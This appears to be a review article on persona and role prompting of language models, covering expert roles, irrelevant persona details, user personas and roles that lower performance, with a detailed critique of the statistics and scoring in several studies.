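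Other relevant details had similarly modest effects. Each step up in education added 0.7 points, and each step closer to the field of the question added 0.2. In most tasks, experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated field did about equally well. With the largest Llama and Gemma models, performance often rose with the persona's education level, in 51% to 88% of tasks, but the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship.

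Irrelevant details could lower scores much more. A name or a favourite colour had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, because the measure uses the lowest score among twelve names or six colours, and the lowest of twelve scores will usually be below the baseline even if names make no difference. But chance is unlikely to explain the largest drop, and names and colours also lowered scores significantly on average.

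Larger models were no more robust to irrelevant details than smaller ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling models to ignore such details, and also tried having them answer without a role and then revise the answer in character. Both methods made the two largest models more robust but tended to lower the smaller models' scores.

Even an irrelevant line such as "Your favorite color is green" can change a model's score, so a change after "You are an expert" may not be due to expertise. Comparing expert roles with irrelevant ones is a better test, and expert roles scored higher on average. But part of that gap arose because irrelevant roles lowered scores, so it overstates what a user gains by adding an expert role to a plain question.

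### Models trained on checkable answers

Most of the models in these studies were trained before developers commonly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem with a checkable answer, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training adjusts the weights to make successful solutions more likely. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Because this training rewards only correct answers, an expert role might affect their accuracy less.

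*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's accuracy varies across 16 roles, from physics professor and carpenter to someone "dumb". Its stability score is the lowest accuracy under any role divided by the highest, so a model that ignored roles would score 1. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B, which had been trained with checkable rewards, scored 0.97. The largest Llama model, which had no such training, scored 0.93, and the largest Gemma model, which had some, scored 0.92. On AIME 2024, a much harder contest, Llama scored higher than Qwen, at 0.71 to 0.67.

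These models differ in many other ways, so Oh and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same school mathematics problems, then tested the copies on MATH500 under all 16 roles.

| Further training | Worst role | Best role | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 17.4 points |
| Checkable rewards | 34.0% | 49.6% | 15.6 points |
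| Checkable rewards, with roles in the training prompts | 41.0% | 48.6% | 7.6 points |

Ordinary training with checkable rewards raised the scores but hardly narrowed the gap, and the stability score fell slightly on easy programming problems. Adding roles to the training prompts made far more difference. The roles in the test had not appeared in training, so the model must have learned something more general than how to handle particular roles. The controlled experiment gives only weak support to Oh and colleagues' claim that checkable rewards are a source of stability.

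They do have a good explanation of why adding roles works. In an idealised version of the training, a role that gives the right answer to a problem with probability μ beforehand gives it afterwards with probability

*k*μ / (*k*μ + 1 − μ)

where *k* is a number greater than 1 that depends on how far training may move the model from its starting point. In other words, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by *k* under every role. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 90% for an expert and 50% for a layperson, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. If *k* is 9, the odds become 81 to 1 and 9 to 1, or about 99% and 90%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to about nine because the expert had little room to improve. This calculation applies to roles that appear in training. Ordinary training leaves them out, which may be why it did so little for stability.

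A stable model could also be one that doesn't play its roles very well. When Oh and colleagues told models to answer as a kindergartener, a grading model more often judged the small Llama model's answers more childlike than those of Qwen3-32B, even though Qwen3-32B is four times its size.

The comparison of 16 roles did not include a prompt with no role, so it cannot show whether an expert role beats the default assistant. Among those roles, expertise made little difference to the largest Llama model, which scored 71.8% as a maths expert and 72.6% as a carpenter. A smaller comparison of seven prompts included one with no role, and Oh and colleagues report that a maths expert often came first. But four of the seven prompts used maths experts, so one of them would come first more than half the time by chance.

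None of the studies above tested the leading models of 2026. The most recent to include leading commercial models were Vaugrante and colleagues' experiments from June 2024. If roles helped GPT-3.5 mainly by getting it to write out its reasoning, they should do little for a reasoning model, which does this anyway. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports gains from roles across tasks and model sizes, but it too raises the question of whether roles still help models trained to reason.

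## Why do the studies disagree?

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, by Khan and colleagues, reports gains of up to 44 percentage points from expert roles. Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles and found no significant gain from any of them. Much of the difference comes from how Khan and colleagues read the answers and which results they put in their main tables. Generous grading can't explain it, because both teams used questions with checkable answers.

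One study tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. Each role prompt told the model it was an expert, such as a mathematician or a physician, and asked it to use that expertise "to think step-by-step before answering". The study compared these prompts with the question alone and with the question followed by "Let's think step by step".

### Answers that the scoring program misses

The 44-point gain came from Gemma3-12b, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra problems with five options each. The model scored 20.9% with the question alone, 23.2% with the step-by-step instruction and 67.3% as an expert software developer. The first two scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing, although the model could do algebra. With no role, it got 86% of the questions right on the algebra section of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 86% on GSM8K, an arithmetic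 test. For MATH, Khan and colleagues had added an instruction telling the models how to format their answers, and the best role raised the algebra score by only half a point.

The low baseline on AQuA therefore probably comes from the program that extracts the answers. It takes the first text in a reply that fits the expected format, such as a capital letter from A to E, and marks the question wrong if it finds none. When a reply works through the algebra first, the program can easily extract the wrong letter, for example from a sentence that begins with "A train" or from a distance called D. Khan and colleagues did not analyse the errors in detail, so we don't know how often this happened.

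Their appendix contains further signs of it. They tried placing each role before the question, after it, and split between the two. As a mathematics educator, Gemma3-12b scored 50.8%, 58.7% and 23.2% in these positions. The expertise was the same each time, so it can't explain a difference of 35 points. Gemma2-9b scored 3.9% as an expert poet, which is ten correct answers out of 254. Random guessing on these algebra questions would get about 50 right. Perhaps the model often answered in verse without giving a letter.

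Losses can be just as misleading, because their size and even their direction depend on the baseline. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, Gemma3-12b scored 85.4% with the question alone, 32.8% with the step-by-step instruction and no role, and 51.4% with its best expert role. The role's score was 34 points below the first baseline and 19 points above the second.

For six models, Khan and colleagues also tested the role without the instruction to think step by step, which separates the two influences. Gemma2-9b had these scores on OpenBookQA:

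| | No role | Expert role |
|---|---|---|
| No step-by-step instruction | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 47.6% | 36.8% |

Khan and colleagues suggest that a rigid role may lead a model to overthink simple questions. But the role on its own did not lower the score here, and the instruction lowered it by 41 points even without a role. The score may instead have dropped because longer replies gave the program more text to misread.

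### The best of 24 prompts

The main tables show only the best role and position for each model and benchmark. Three of the smaller OpenAI models tried eight roles in three positions, which makes 24 prompts. Most of the open models tried six, because Khan and colleagues had each model choose two roles from the list of eight. The appendix gives all the scores, so we can compare the best prompt with the average one. These are the results on AQuA:

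| Model | Question alone | "Step by step" | Average of 24 role prompts | Best of 24 role prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1% | 85.0% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76.0% | 71.7% | 66.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 69.3% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

On average, roles made two of the three models worse, although the last column suggests that they helped all three. For GPT-4.1-nano, only one of the 24 prompts beat the question alone, and it used the role of an expert physician. Moving that role from before the question to after it lowered the score from 78.0% to 52.4%. The expert mathematician role scored at least ten points below the question alone, wherever it was placed. Roles helped GPT-4o-mini on average, but by four points over the step-by-step instruction rather than the nine in the main table.

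Even if all 24 prompts were equally good, the best score would look like a gain. Suppose each has a true accuracy of 60%, meaning that it would get 60% right on an endless supply of similar questions. On a test of *n* questions, the score will typically miss the true accuracy *p* by the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 254) ≈ 0.031

If 24 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each measured score has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, some prompts will score above 60% by luck and others below. The highest of 24 independent scores is on average about 1.95 standard errors, or 6 points, above the true value. The top-scoring prompt will therefore score about 66%, even though it is no better than the others. With six prompts, the highest score is on average 1.27 standard errors, or about four points, above the true value.

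The real scores aren't independent, because every prompt faces the same 254 questions. If the test happens to contain many problems that the model finds easy, all 24 scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't help one prompt to beat another. When every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

bias ≈ 1.95 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the bias from 6 points to about 4.2, and a correlation of 0.75 reduces it to 3. Both biases are larger than the two points GPT-4.1-nano appeared to gain.

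Khan and colleagues also report that roles beat the better of the two baselines in about two-thirds of cases, which is fewer wins than luck alone would produce. If roles made no difference, each of the six role prompts and two baselines would be equally likely to score highest, so a role would win 75% of the time. With 24 role prompts, a role would win 92% of the time. These percentages hold even when the scores are correlated, provided every pair of prompts is equally correlated. This is only a rough check, since the prompts differ in more than their roles.

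The same problem affects their conclusion about which roles work. They found that the mathematician role beat the baselines most often on mathematical tests, but nearly all the open models had chosen it as one of their two roles for these tests, so it had more chances to beat them than other roles did. On AQuA, the best role for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini was a literacy specialist.

Replacing "expert" with "amateur" in the winning prompts also lowered nearly every score. But a prompt that wins partly by luck will tend to do worse after any change, even one that doesn't matter. Switching to "amateur" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's score on AQuA by 0.4 points, which is one question.

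A fairer method is to choose the best prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. This is also closer to what a user needs, since someone with a new question can't tell which of 24 prompts gave the right answer.

### The wording of the role

Models can be sensitive to small changes in wording, so two teams that test the same role in different words may get different results. Kong and colleagues, for example, raised their score on AQuA by almost seven points by rewording a maths teacher prompt.

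Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, measured how much of the variation between roles could be due to wording. They gave seven chat models 162 personas, including occupations, nationalities, religions, political ideologies and named politicians. They also tested "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote, such as "supportive aide", "dependable underling" and "propitious supporter". The paraphrases mean roughly the same thing, so any differences in their scores should come from the wording.

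We can use the paraphrases to estimate how much variation is left for the persona to explain. If wording affects all personas equally and independently of their meaning, then:

share left for the persona = 1 − (spread of paraphrases)² / (spread of personas)²

If the standard deviation of scores across paraphrases were half that across personas, wording would account for a quarter of the variance across personas and the persona itself for the other three-quarters. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that scores varied more across personas than across paraphrases for every model and dataset, which suggests that the persona accounted for some of the variation in every case. Scores for the paraphrases mostly stayed close to the score with no role. The paper plots both spreads but doesn't report the persona's share of the variance.

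This probably overestimates the share, because all the paraphrases describe the character that a chat model plays anyway. Asking the default assistant to be a "supportive aide" may hardly change the model's behaviour, while two descriptions of a less familiar character could have quite different effects. In the paper, for example, Gemma-7b refused to answer 28.7% of the time as a "black person" but only 3.0% of the time as an "african american person". Luz de Araujo and Roth note that the two terms don't mean exactly the same thing, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. A better test would be to paraphrase each persona and compare the variation within personas with the variation between them.

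Results also depend on which personas and models are tested. The largest difference was on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, where GPT-3.5 scored 38.6 points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". If all 162 personas had a true accuracy of about 60%, chance alone would spread their scores over about nine points, so most of this gap must be real. Some of it may come from refusals, since models were more reluctant to play the fascist than any other ideological persona. In any case, the gap is little evidence about expertise. For GPT-4, the gap between the best and worst personas, averaged over three datasets, was only 4.6 points. Testing a few professions on GPT-4 might therefore show no effect, even though testing a wide range of characters on GPT-3.5 would show a very large one.

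The effect of an expert role also depended on how narrow the subject was. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all 193 prompts by their average score across models on MMLU. The prompt with no role came first on the whole test. The psychologist came 56th overall, 20th on the social sciences and first on psychology, where the prompt with no role came third. On law, the lawyer personas did worse on average than the prompt with no role. On health, where the prompt with no role came first, the medical personas ranked about 59th on average. These ranks don't show how large the differences were, but testing only psychology would have led to a different conclusion from testing only medicine.

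### Recalling facts and following instructions

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, think the studies disagree because they use different kinds of tasks. In their own experiments, they tested expert roles of three lengths. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, where another model grades written answers out of ten, the longest roles raised the grade in five of eight categories, including writing and role play. On one safety benchmark, a "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

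Hu and colleagues say the effect of a persona depends on when the model learned the ability being tested. A model learns facts and logic in pretraining, by predicting text, and learns tone, format and refusal later, in chat training. A persona is an instruction, so it strengthens what the model learned in chat training but may interfere with recalling facts. If this is right, it would explain why Xu and colleagues, who had a model grade written answers, found a large benefit, while Zheng and colleagues, who counted correct answers, found none.

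The paper's own results only partly support this explanation. If a role interferes with recall, it should lower scores across subjects. When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B roles matched to the subject, its scores fell by about five points in the social sciences and six in the miscellaneous subjects, but didn't change in science and the humanities. Llama-3.1-8B's social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. A model could score this low if it kept choosing the same letter or if the scoring program misread its answers.

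Mistral-7B got worse in all eight categories of MT-Bench, including writing and role play, which should improve with a persona. Its grade for writing fell from 8.05 to 7.45, and its grade for role play from 8.60 to 7.05. Hu and colleagues argue that models with less training in following system prompts respond less to roles, and they count Mistral among them. This could explain a smaller gain than other models made, but not why Mistral's average grade fell by more than a point and a half.

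MT-Bench also has only ten questions in each category. Hu and colleagues describe a question about rolling two dice on which Mistral scored 9 with no role and 1.5 as a maths expert. This one question is enough to lower its category's average by 0.75, which is more than the largest changes they base their explanation on (0.65, for coding and for extracting information from text). In the fuller results for Qwen2.5-7B, the coding grade fell from 7.40 to 6.75, but the margins of error were 0.58 and 1.0, so the role may have made no difference.

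With so few questions, it is easy to find a reason for each result afterwards. Hu and colleagues list reasoning among the abilities that a model learns before chat training, so an expert role should damage it. But the grade for reasoning rose by 0.40, which they attributed to better formatting. They could have supported this explanation better by predicting which categories would rise and then testing that prediction on several hundred new questions.

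Hu and colleagues found that longer roles lowered MMLU scores more, but they did not test a passage of similar length that assigned no role. The larger drop could therefore come from added text that has nothing to do with expertise. They recognise this problem for two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Every persona improved these models' grades for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field, so they conclude that the models benefited from the extra context rather than the expertise.

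Their practical advice may still be sound. Telling a chat model to monitor safety is close to telling it to refuse harmful requests, so it unsurprisingly refuses more of them. Such an instruction can change a model's behavior without changing its knowledge.

### Depth and clarity

When a question has no correct answer, the result depends on the grader's criteria. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions in six fields, including medicine, law and finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from one to five on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

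One prompt was a plain line such as "You are an expert economist". For the others, Xiao and colleagues wrote fuller descriptions of 38 experts to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology. In the version that worked best, a third model picked the most suitable expert for each question from a shortlist.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Average of all six qualities |
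|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Plain expert line | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Full description, chosen by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost identical because the experts' answers gained depth but lost clarity. The plain expert line raised depth by 0.185 and lowered clarity by 0.180. A grader who weighed only these two qualities, and weighed them equally, would rate the answers with and without that line almost equally, but a slight preference for either quality would decide which answer won. Many studies ask a grader to pick the better answer, which leaves this weighting to the grader. That may be why Xu and colleagues found such a strong preference for expert answers, which were also longer.

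The accuracy grades suggest that the persona mostly changed the model's manner rather than its ability. If the persona had given the model access to knowledge it couldn't otherwise use, its answers should have contained fewer mistakes. These grades are weaker evidence than scores on a test with fixed answers, because a grading model can mark down only the mistakes it notices. But the result agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found on MMLU.

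Greater depth may not show that the role gave the model a new ability. An answer about chest pain that mentions a warning sign is more useful than one that leaves it out, even if neither contains a mistake. But the model may have been able to mention the sign all along and left it out because nobody asked for that much detail. One could test this by dropping the role and asking for a detailed, technical answer. If that produced the same depth, the role would be just one way of asking for it. Xiao and colleagues did not include such a prompt, and their full descriptions combined the role with encouragement to write like a specialist. The plain line is the better test of the role alone, and it had about two-thirds of their effect on depth and half their effect on clarity.

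Changing a model's manner can improve some answers. Full role descriptions scored slightly higher than no role on questions that asked for advice (4.40 against 4.38) but lower on those that asked for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). They did best in medicine and psychology, where good answers have a careful, professional tone. Someone who asks how raising interest rates brings down inflation would probably prefer the clearer answer with no role. Three-quarters of the questions asked for advice, so a different mix would have produced a different average.

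### Personas that describe the user

Researchers also use the word "persona" for a description of the person asking. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), the prompt describes the user, for example as a junior developer who is a woman from Brazil, but doesn't ask the model to play that person. Gupta and colleagues combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience into 18 personas, and compared each with a neutral prompt on 1,055 programming problems. They ran every program against hidden tests, so the scores didn't depend on a grader's judgment.

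The two models tested gave opposite results. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and scored 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points lower with each of the 18 personas. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 36.7% with the neutral prompt and scored 3.4 to 5.7 points higher with each persona.

The eighteen results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they appear because they all depend on the same neutral run. If that run happened to go well, every persona would look harmful. Even if all 19 prompts were equally good, the neutral one would have a one in 19 chance (about 5%) of coming first. For Gemini, only one persona, a non-binary junior developer from India, was significantly worse after Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

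Chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-OSS-120B, where all 18 differences were significant, but unfinished answers affect its scores. The model often reached its length limit before it finished an answer, and Gupta and colleagues counted these problems as unsolved. This happened 275 times with the neutral prompt and between 177 and 228 times with each persona. Among finished answers, about 49.6% were correct with the neutral prompt and 51.0% with the personas, so the gap shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1.4. The true effect may be a little larger, because most of the unfinished answers were to hard problems and excluding them leaves the neutral prompt with an easier set, but most of the apparent gain still comes from the model leaving fewer answers unfinished with the personas.

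The personas changed Gemini's manner much more than its accuracy. About 65% of its replies contained a greeting such as "Hola" or "Namaste", and about a third contained text in the developer's supposed native language, although the prompts were in English. Its code's score on an index of how easy a program is to maintain also fell, from 75.6 with the neutral prompt to 65.8 when the persona was a junior woman from Spain. Part of this drop may come from the extra text, since Gupta and colleagues point out that comments in another language can affect the index by making a program longer. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant change on the same index.

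Comparing the personas with one another avoids relying on the neutral run. Gemini solved an average of 66.5% of the problems when the user was a senior developer and 65.4% when the user was a junior one. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 41.5% and 40.9%. Both models did slightly better with the senior developer. Perhaps the models wrote simpler programs for junior developers, and these more often failed the hidden tests or ran too slowly to pass them.

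## Can a role make a model less able?

Expert roles rarely raise a chat model's score by much, but other roles can lower it a lot, as simulator theory predicts. It is less clear whether a lower score means that the model can't solve the problem while playing the role, or that it solves the problem and then gives the answer that suits the character.

### Children and the wrong experts

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023). In one experiment, Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion weights, played a game with two slot machines. One machine pays more on average, and the player has ten turns to find out which and profit from it. The prompt gave the model an age and listed its earlier choices and winnings. The model played 12,000 games at each age.

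Average winnings rose with the stated age up to 20, then levelled off. To find out why, Salewski and colleagues fitted the model's choices to a formula:

P(machine 1) = Φ(β₁*V* + β₂*U*)

Here *V* is how much better machine 1 looks from the winnings so far, *U* is how much more uncertain its average payout is than machine 2's, and Φ converts the total into a probability. A player with a large β₁ mostly picks the machine that looks better, while a player with a large β₂ often tries the less familiar one. As the age in the prompt increased from 2 to 20, β₁ rose and β₂ fell. The machines' average payouts differ much more than either machine's payout varies from turn to turn, so one try of each usually shows which is better, and further exploring wastes turns. Real children also explore more than adults, and the model reproduced this with only an age in the prompt. But the experiment compared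 the ages only with one another, so we can't tell whether young roles lowered the winnings or older ones raised them.

The second experiment, on MMLU, has a similar problem. Vicuna and ChatGPT both did best as an expert in the subject of the question, such as high school computer science, less well as an expert in another subject from the same field, and worst as an expert from a different field. Salewski and colleagues concluded that models can do better when they play experts, but the same results would also appear if matching the expert to the subject had no effect and a mismatch made the models do worse.

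The study compared expert roles with four "neutral" roles (a student, an average student, a person and an average person) rather than with no role at all. ChatGPT did about as well in the neutral roles as it did as an expert in the right field, which suggests that much of the gap between right-field and wrong-field experts came from the wrong roles lowering scores. Vicuna's results are harder to interpret. In three of the paper's example subjects, every kind of expert beat the neutral roles, even experts from the wrong field, perhaps because being "average" lowered the score. Adding "black", "white", "male" or "female" to an expert role also lowered scores, much as irrelevant names do.

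The prompt was "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?", which is a request to predict the persona's answer. An expert in world religions might well get a chemistry question wrong, so a model that gives a wrong answer may be following the instruction correctly.

### Refusals and wrong answers

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) included a no-role baseline. The study assigned 19 social identities to four chat models and tested them on 24 sets of questions, on subjects from mathematics and programming to law and ethics. None of these identities gives a person any reason to do worse. When ChatGPT-3.5 was asked directly, its answer was that physical disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

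The model nevertheless scored at least 35% lower, in relative terms, as a physically disabled person or a religious person than as "a human". Its score as "a human" was no different from its score with no role. As a man, a woman or a Caucasian person, its overall score did not drop significantly. Many of the lost marks came from refusals. As a disabled person, the model wrote that it could not do mathematical calculations, and as a religious person it wrote that it lacked the expertise to answer a physics question.

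Refusals made up 58% of the errors for the disabled persona, 49% for the religious persona, and under 11% for personas defined by politics, race or gender. The remaining errors were wrong answers.

These are shares of all errors, including those the model would make in any role, so they understate how much of the drop comes from refusals. Suppose the model scores 60% as a human and 39% as a disabled person, a relative drop of 35%. As a disabled person, it gets 61% of the questions wrong. If 58% of these errors are refusals, it refuses about 35% of all the questions and answers the other 65%. It gets 39 of every 65 it answers right, which is again 60%, so refusals could account for the whole drop in this example.

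Gupta and colleagues checked this by comparing pairs of personas only on questions that the model answered in both roles. The gap between the able-bodied and disabled personas shrank but did not disappear. On college mathematics, the model still scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. This is one of 120 comparisons, each based on a single run per persona, so luck may have inflated the gap. Even so, large gaps remained, which suggests that some roles also made the model less accurate.

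The evidence is weaker for GPT-4 Turbo. Although 42% of the personas did significantly worse than the "human" persona on at least one of the 24 sets of questions, chance alone could produce a similar share. If each comparison had a 2.5% chance of showing a false drop and the comparisons were independent, about 45% of harmless personas would do significantly worse on at least one set. ChatGPT-3.5's average losses as a disabled or religious person are far too large to be due to chance.

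The instructions may also have encouraged the model to do badly. One of the three versions said that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". If a model associates a group with low ability, following this instruction would mean acting on the stereotype. The size of the effect depended on the instruction. Under the worst of the three, the average drop for the disabled persona was 53% instead of 40%.

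Telling the model not to refuse, to avoid stereotypes, or to treat the role as equal to any human made little difference. Adding a relevant profession helped much more. The gap shrank considerably when the role changed from a physically disabled person to "a physically disabled lawyer" for legal questions or a historian for history questions. An expert role may therefore help undo the harm of another role, even if it adds little when no other role is assigned.

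Some newer models refuse to take on the role. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that HER-32B, a model built for role play, sometimes declined to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping vulnerable groups. ChatGPT-3.5 had accepted the role and then refused to answer the question. We can't tell from either refusal whether the model could have answered.

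### Playing a young child

A persona's age should affect a model's ability, though the persona's social identity shouldn't. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. The conversations included false-belief tasks. In one task, Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent in the conversation then asks where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't take into account that Maxi didn't see his mother move the chocolate. From about the age of four, most children say the cupboard.

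The simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language as their age increased. The researchers conclude that models can lower their abilities to suit a character. However, GPT-4 usually answered the chocolate question correctly even when playing a one-year-old, sometimes in baby talk ("Cup-cup! Choco!"). As in Hugging Face's pirate example, the role changed the style of the answer but not its content. The task is famous, so the models had probably seen it in training, which may have made the right answer hard to suppress.

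The study's scores leave out replies that named neither the cupboard nor the drawer, so a role can make a model much less useful without lowering its score. Leaving these replies out is sensible if the aim is to test reasoning about other minds, since a child who babbles may not have understood the question.

In one version, the model first explained, as an expert in child development, how children come to understand other minds, and then played the child. GPT-4 answered more like a child with this prompt than when it was simply told the child's age, but the method didn't always work. One simulated two-year-old gave the correct answer, the cupboard, followed by a note in brackets saying that a child of this age would get the question wrong. The note described the right theory but misapplied it by saying that the chocolate was last left in the cupboard, so the answer that was meant to be wrong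 was correct.

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls the word "downplay" a shortcut and instead says that models can simulate entities with various cognitive abilities. This wording avoids suggesting that the network works out the right answer and hides it, which the experiment did not test.

### Playing a weak student

A year later, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* They asked seven models to answer 100 questions from the arithmetic test GSM8K as a student who is weak or strong at maths. In early trials, a single sentence saying that the student was above or below average produced identical answers, so they wrote much longer prompts. The weak student's prompt listed four kinds of difficulty, such as careless errors and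 counting on fingers, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. In another version, the model reviewed its answer and revised it to fit the role better.

| Model | No role | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
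| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The weak student lowered scores by an average of 13 points, while the strong student raised them by less than one. Several models had almost no room to improve, but even GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller Llama, which did, gained only two or three points. This fits the predicted asymmetry but is not a clean test of it, because the weak student's prompt explicitly asked for mistakes. A model may follow that instruction whatever character it is playing.

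Senthil Kumar and colleagues emphasise how often the models failed to play the role. o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, answered 99% of the questions correctly as a weak student. Its manner did change, and a grading model rated the contrast between its answers as a weak and a strong student at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. o1 often made a mistake in its working and then corrected it, perhaps because its training had rewarded checking. Some models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, can fail much more convincingly when they get a second attempt.

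Later studies have mostly found the same difficulty. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly". The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, with GPT-5.4 at 97.4%, while the pupils in the comparison group scored 68.7%. The main results don't include scores without the role, but the role can't have lowered the score of the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, by more than 1.5 points.

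Balog and Bakken conclude that more capable models make less realistic pupils, but Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, found that more capable models were generally better at staying within a pupil's limits. The prompts probably explain the difference. The description "typical fifth-grader" doesn't specify which questions to miss. The pupils in the second study had detailed profiles of what they knew and which misconceptions they held, and more capable models follow such profiles better, as they do other instructions. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) also found that stronger models could hold back knowledge that the prompt marked as unknown, whereas Qwen3-8B often revealed it.

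The study of detailed profiles began with 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. All were chosen because the pupil had broken its profile at least once, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. In the conversations about subtraction with borrowing, 67% of the violations consisted of knowledge or methods that the pupil wasn't supposed to have. Xu and colleagues then put the same teachers' questions to five model configurations. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original failures, failed again on subtraction 62% of the time when it saw only the question and 88% of the time when it saw the conversation leading up to it.

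They suggest that conversation makes it harder to maintain a misconception, because the model also has to respond to the teacher. But replaying the conversation that led to a failure is bound to make the same failure more likely. When the model generated a new, similar conversation, the failure rate was 70%, only eight points higher than for the isolated question. Choosing cases where GPT-5.3-chat had failed also makes other models look better by comparison, which may exaggerate the advantage of the stronger GPT-5.5.

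### Steering the model instead of asking it

All of these studies put the role in the prompt, where the model may treat it as a request to play a part. Chen and colleagues avoided this by adjusting neurons to steer their models towards different personalities. They identified which neurons were active more often in text showing one end of a trait, and which were active more often in text showing the other end. While the model answered, they raised the activity of one group and suppressed the other.

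The 39.5-point fall in reasoning under low extraversion looks too large to come from personality, since nothing people write about introverts suggests that they reason this badly. The four models averaged 61.8% on BBH without steering, so they scored about 22% when steered toward low extraversion. An unsteered Qwen model with only 1.5 billion weights scored 35.6%.

All ten personalities, including opposite ones, improved instruction-following, so the steering itself probably caused some of the improvement there too. The baseline may also have been too low. Without steering, the 14-billion-weight Qwen scored 41.4% on this test and the 7-billion-weight version 44.6%, although the larger model did better on all five other tests. Steering the same number of randomly chosen neurons by the same amount would help separate the effect of the trait from the effect of disturbing the model, but the paper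 includes no such control.

Models did better on average at the high end of openness, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and at the low end of neuroticism. Chen and colleagues found that the direction of the effect matched research on people in 14 of 19 cases. A simpler explanation is that steering a model away from its default character may harm performance more than steering it further towards that character. A chat model's default assistant is already curious, friendly, careful and calm, which puts it closer to the better end of each trait.

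### Is the ability absent or withheld?

A model playing a seven-year-old might say that a ball's acceleration is zero at the top of its flight. The ability is absent under that role if the network never worked out the right answer, and withheld if it worked out the answer and then produced what a child would say. The score is the same in both cases, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

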